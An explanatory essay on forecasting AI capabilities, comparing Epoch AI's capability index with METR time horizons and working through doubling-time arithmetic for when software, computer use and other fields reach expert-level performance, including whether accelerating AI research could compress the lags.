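Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

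This difference matters most for fields that nobody has tested. In a deep world, AI should improve in those fields too, perhaps from a low level. It might hardly improve in a contingent world until a developer invests in suitable training data. Epoch AI sees the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though Epoch AI notes that this training could still improve performance elsewhere.

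FutureTech's survey provides some evidence for the deep world. Newer models did better by similar amounts in most job families, and developers are unlikely to have invested equally in all of them. But the survey covered only short written answers, and general skill at writing and reasoning might carry over between jobs more easily than the ability to finish long assignments. Epoch AI suggests testing AI on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability. However, outsiders rarely know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

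### Does capability have equal units?

Both the single-ability model and the comparison of rates assume that a unit of progress means the same thing everywhere. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Going from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but the steps on a mathematics test aren't equal in this way. A person who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

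The Epoch index addresses the problem by converting scores into units of capability. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 50% to 88% is two. Lewis objects that these distances come from the equation Ho and colleagues chose, not from the data. An equation in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100% fits almost exactly as well. The index also assumes that the curves for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks have the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores support a ranking of the models but not the distances between them.

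Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that it measures capability either. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a larger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI can do would appear as exponential growth in time horizons. On METR's suite, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points in the overall score.

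Lewis also questions whether the Epoch index and METR's horizons, which both seem to speed up in 2024, confirm each other. Ho and colleagues put the index's change in April, when its yearly growth rose from 0.35 units to 0.69. Around that time, researchers introduced many new reasoning tests, just as models trained to reason appeared. Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks have curves about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition between its very short software tasks and its longer ones, so the two measures may share a distortion. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer tests could be steeper without biasing the capability estimates. But Ho and colleagues' method also found false accelerations in 38% of simulated cases with steady progress, so the change in the index is weak evidence of faster progress by itself.

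One reader objected in the comments under Lewis's essay that temperature has the same problem. A thermometer that uses the expansion of a gas and one that uses electrical conductivity can disagree everywhere except at the two points where their makers set them to agree. Scientists still use such scales, and they check whether the readings predict outcomes they care about. By this standard, the Epoch index deserves some trust because it predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. It has not been shown to predict how well AI does a particular occupation's work, which is a harder test.

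Another commenter argued that the index and the time horizon express the same progress in different units, so a straight line in one and an exponential curve in the other do not conflict. Lewis makes much the same point and adds that neither unit is inherently a better measure of capability. The choice of curve affects the distances between particular models more than the broad picture. The models' ranks on the index have a correlation of about 0.97 with their original index values.

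Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad alternative, because people care about money directly. But extrapolating a trend can be unreliable even when it is measured in a natural unit such as money. One commenter calculated that Anthropic's revenue, if it kept growing at its recent pace, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Lewis's argument refutes the unqualified claim that AI improves equally fast in every field, because whether the rates match can depend on the unit used to measure progress, as it does for software and the survey's tasks.

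The choice of scale does not affect the date on which AI passes a fixed human standard. Suppose AI matches bookkeepers on one set of tasks in March and contract lawyers on another in November. Stretching or compressing either scale leaves both dates and the eight-month lag unchanged, as long as the order of scores stays the same. The scale does matter for fields where AI has not yet reached the standard, because a forecast has to assume how progress will continue. Straight-line forecasts in percentages, log-odds and task length will each give a different date.

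## Working out how far apart domains reach expert level

The simplest forecast for a field where AI falls short of the expert standard assumes that AI's time horizon there will keep doubling at a constant pace. The current horizon h, the horizon H that expert-level work in the field requires, and the doubling time D then determine when AI will reach that standard.

time to expert level = D × log₂(H ÷ h)

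The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Going from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes three doublings, or a year if each takes four months.

METR's data provide estimates of h and D, but nobody has measured H. A forecaster therefore has to decide what length of task an AI must complete, and how reliably, to count as expert.

### Equal rates

In METR's study of nine benchmarks, AI's horizon in early 2025 was roughly 50 times shorter in computer use than in software. If both fields have a doubling time of four months and the same required horizon, the lag between them is

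4 × log₂(50) = 4 × 5.6 = 23 months.

METR likewise put computer use about two years behind. The required horizon cancels out of this calculation, so the lag is 23 months whether that horizon is an hour or a month.

An error in the size of the gap has little effect on the estimated lag, because the formula uses the gap's logarithm. METR's full range for the gap, 40-fold to 100-fold, gives lags of 21 to 27 months. The doubling time has a larger effect, since the range METR found in most fields, two to six months, gives lags of 11 to 34 months.

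Errors in the human times fall in between. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's software horizons equals 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months. If the software times were too long by that factor and the computer-use times too short by the same factor, the estimated lag would be off by almost ten months.

### Unequal rates

Tesla's driving system had a doubling time of about 20 months in METR's study, compared with four months for software. Software therefore doubled three times a year and driving 0.6 times, a difference that multiplies the gap between them by about five every year.

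Suppose software and driving both start with a horizon of 100 minutes, which doubles every four months for software and every 20 months for driving. Software then reaches 200 minutes 16 months before driving does, and each further doubling of the bar adds another 16 months to the lag. With a bar of 40 hours, software arrives after 18 months and driving after 92, a lag of more than six years. Two people who agree on all the measurements could therefore disagree by years about how far behind driving is, because they set different bars.

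Driving is an extreme case, and the Tesla data are weak, but smaller differences in pace can also change the lag by months. If computer use doubled every five months instead of four, it would reach a 40-hour horizon 33 months after software does, rather than 23. Because the rates may not be equal, any lag calculated from a single shared doubling time could easily be wrong by ten months.

### Different bars for different fields

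Professional work does not come in tasks of the same length in every field. These are the arrival times from early 2025, with a four-month doubling time throughout:

| Field | Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 40 hours | 4.6 | 18 months |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 40 hours | 10.2 | 41 months |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.3 | 9 months |

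If the threshold for expert level is 40-hour tasks in both domains, software reaches it almost two years before computer use. If the threshold for computer use is only ten-minute tasks, computer use reaches expert level nine months before software, although its time horizon is still far shorter than software's. The two would reach expert level at the same time if the threshold for computer use were 48 minutes.

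The estimated date when AI reaches expert level in computer use depends on which test sets the bar. Tasks in the original OSWorld typically take about two minutes. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes about 48 times as long, and 69.6% of its tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. At four months per doubling, using the new median instead of the old one makes the estimated date 22 months later, which is about as large as the whole gap between computer use and software.

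Ten minutes is probably too low for anyone whose job consists of connected work across several programs, but it might be reasonable for someone who processes many short, separate forms. A single date for "computer use" doesn't reflect this difference.

### How long a crossing takes

So far the bar has been success half the time. With METR's average slope, the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by 0.6 with each doubling of the horizon. Going from 10% to 90% success means going from −2.2 to 2.2 in log-odds, so it takes

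4.4 ÷ 0.6 = 7.3 doublings,

or about 29 months at four months each. That is longer than the 23-month lag between software and computer use, so AI begins to succeed in computer use before it has become reliable in software. The table follows both fields on tasks of the same length, starting when software is at 10%:

| Months | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 40% | 2% |
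| 24 | 80% | 12% |
| 36 | 96% | 45% |
| 48 | 99% | 83% |

For about seven months, AI's success rate in both fields is between 10% and 90%. Which field AI has "reached" during that time depends on the success rate required. Software passes 50% in month 15 and computer use in month 37, a gap of 22 months, but computer use passes 50% eight months after software passes 90%.

Differences in required reliability alone can make AI reach expert level later in one field than in another. Compared with 50% success, 80% success at the same task length takes 2.3 more doublings of AI's time horizon, and 99% takes 7.7 more. If AI's time horizon is the same and grows at the same rate in two fields, but one requires 80% success and the other 99%, AI reaches expert level in the stricter field 21 months later. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, suggests that people need higher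 reliability where failure is costly or success is hard for the user to check. By that reasoning, AI might reach expert level relatively early in software, even if it were no better at software than at other work, since engineers can test code and undo many mistakes.

These figures assume that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace. Other readers of the essay noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to return to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3, while the 50% horizon kept growing faster. If that continued, the wait for reliable AI would lengthen with each generation. One reader suspected that the latest 50% estimates were noisy, and another said that some METR staff thought so too. METR's alternative curves in March lowered recent 50% horizons and raised the 80% ones, which supports that suspicion.

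### How the 2025 lag held up

If METR's early 2025 levels are projected forward, AI's time horizon on software tasks rises from 100 minutes to 40 hours in 18 months, by September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and its horizon was about 40 hours, according to press reports.

Computer use should have risen from two minutes in March 2025 to about 27 minutes in June 2026 and 38 minutes in August. The completion rates on *OSWorld 2.0* imply about 20 minutes in June and 40 to 65 minutes in August.

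Software's horizon was 100 minutes in March 2025. At four months per doubling, it would have passed 40 minutes around October 2024 and 65 minutes around January 2025. Computer use was in that range in August 2026, so it was 19 to 22 months behind. If the computer-use horizon is off by a factor of two, the lag changes by four months. METR's estimate of two years has held up well, considering that it relied on an assumed slope and on a test whose tasks took about two minutes.

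AI has improved at computer use but has stayed nearly the same distance behind its performance in software. It has also passed the old human score on two-minute tasks, much as would be expected from the lower bar in the earlier calculation.

If the time horizon for computer use keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 40 hours around the middle of 2028. That date may be too early, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes in software. Computer use has only recently passed 30 minutes, so if its tasks behave like software tasks, the next tenfold increase could take longer than the 13 months this rate implies. But growth in software did not slow down after its horizon passed 30 minutes. The horizon grew about 24-fold in the next 18 months, perhaps because AI development was speeding up.

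### What faster progress does to the lag

If progress speeds up equally in every field, the gap in doublings stays the same, but each doubling takes less time, so every lag shrinks.

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how large this effect could be. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this range as a confidence interval, but METR's wording suggests a looser judgement.

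Starting from a doubling time of four months, the range has these consequences if the speed-up applies equally to every field:

| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Lag for a 50-fold gap | Lag for a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 23 months | 40 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.1 months | 17 months | 31 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 11 months | 20 months |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 8 months | 13 months |

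It is too early to use the row for a doubled pace as a forecast. METR's estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from time horizons. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that the figure may be lower in that case because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

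Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend once unreleased internal models are included.

Time horizons have not shown such a large change. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months, which puts the lag for a 50-fold gap at 20 months, with a range of 12 to 28 months across their interval. A doubled pace would imply a doubling time of two months, just below their interval for the doubling time. This does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because the horizon trend covers several developers and the models METR could test.

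A speed-up also shortens the lag only if the slower field speeds up too. Suppose the doubling time falls to two months in software but stays at four in computer use. Software then reaches 40 hours after nine months instead of 18, but computer use still takes 41 months, so the lag grows from 23 months to 32. METR's assessment covers well-specified tasks, where a program or an answer key can usually confirm success. Progress on work that depends on judgement may not have sped up as much, or at all.

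Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that it would return to a doubling every seven months during 2026 and 2027, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. At that pace, a 50-fold gap would take 40 months to close. METR's November figure shows no sign of this slowdown.

### The case for staggered arrival

The strongest evidence that domains reach expert level at different times is that computer use has lagged software by about two years, both in METR's 2025 estimate and in the 2026 results. This observed lag requires no assumption about future progress. AI has had a time horizon of more than an hour in software since early 2025, and it is only now approaching that in computer use.

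Other gaps may be larger, since METR expects time horizons in paid work to span several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, each tenfold difference means a lag of 13 months, so fields a thousandfold apart would reach the same level more than three years apart. The hardest skills would determine when AI had reached expert level everywhere.

Gaps also exist within a single field. The success rates Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents suggest that they are about four doublings, or 16 months, further ahead at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code, if both kinds of task are equally long. There may therefore be no single date when AI reaches expert level in a field, and it may reach that level on the field's last important tasks well after it does on the first tasks of a field expected to be slower.

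The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work would take five doublings, or 20 months, to close. He also compares OpenAI's internal data with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, and finds a 111-fold gap, which would take 27 months. Gaps of the same size in every field would delay every arrival equally, so they would stagger arrivals further only if they were larger in some fields than in others. That seems likely, since a software test resembles an engineer's job more closely than any current test resembles a manager's, but nobody has measured the difference.

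Naam adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. If that continues, each field will take longer to reach expert level, and small differences in how fast the horizon grows or how much reliability a field requires will put years between the dates when fields get there.

### The case for near-simultaneous arrival

The opposing case begins with evidence that the same advances help several fields at once. Epoch AI fitted competing trends to four measures of capability and tested how well each trend predicted results left out of the fitting. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, seem to have caused the speed-up. If new training methods keep lifting fields together,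 the fields that lag behind will not need separate breakthroughs.

Even if domains progress at the same pace, a 50-fold gap takes about 20 months to cross at the latest rate, so progress has to speed up a great deal more for them to reach expert level at nearly the same time. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could happen. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, reasons backwards from its headline figure. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in computing power requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Developing new methods also takes computing power for experiments. If researchers' labour and experiments matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be roughly the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times.

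Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so Cotra thinks the necessary gain is now perhaps tenfold, as if researchers had ten days of working time each day. This estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Better AI could increase that gain, which would produce still better AI, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

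Her argument is about the speed of progress rather than the order of fields, but it also affects the lags between them. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. From the levels of early 2025, software reaches 40 hours after 15 months and computer use after 26. The lag falls from 23 months to 11, because computer use makes its last doublings when progress is fastest. If the speed-up never stopped, all the doublings would fit into 40 months, so even fields a millionfold apart would reach 40 hours within that time. Nobody expects the pattern to continue without limit, but a speed-up of this kind could make the lag short even between fields with very different levels of ability.

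Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, and cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. On the constant-rate forecast, computer use would not reach a 40-hour horizon until about a year after that. AI research would therefore reach expert level early, and automating it would bring the other fields' arrival dates closer together. On this view, the measurements from 2025 and 2026 show fields reaching expert level at different times because they were made before the important acceleration.

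The most doubtful step is the assumption that faster AI research would speed up progress in every field. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers see early signs of such contributions. If AI research depends on the same judgement that agents lack elsewhere, it may be one of the later fields in which AI reaches expert level. Some skills may also require data or experience that faster research cannot supply quickly.

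Even the moderate version of this view requires much faster progress than METR has measured. The doubling time would have to fall to about one month, more than three times as fast as the latest trend, for a 50-fold gap to take less than six months, and to about five weeks for a thousandfold gap to take less than a year.

METR also gave the near-simultaneous reading some support in 2025, when it suggested that fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. If horizons double every four months, going from ten seconds to 40 hours takes 13.8 doublings, or about four years and seven months. Someone who counts arrivals within the same five years as simultaneous can therefore accept METR's estimates without assuming any acceleration, though for someone planning a year ahead, the same estimates mean that fields arrive one after another over a long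 period.
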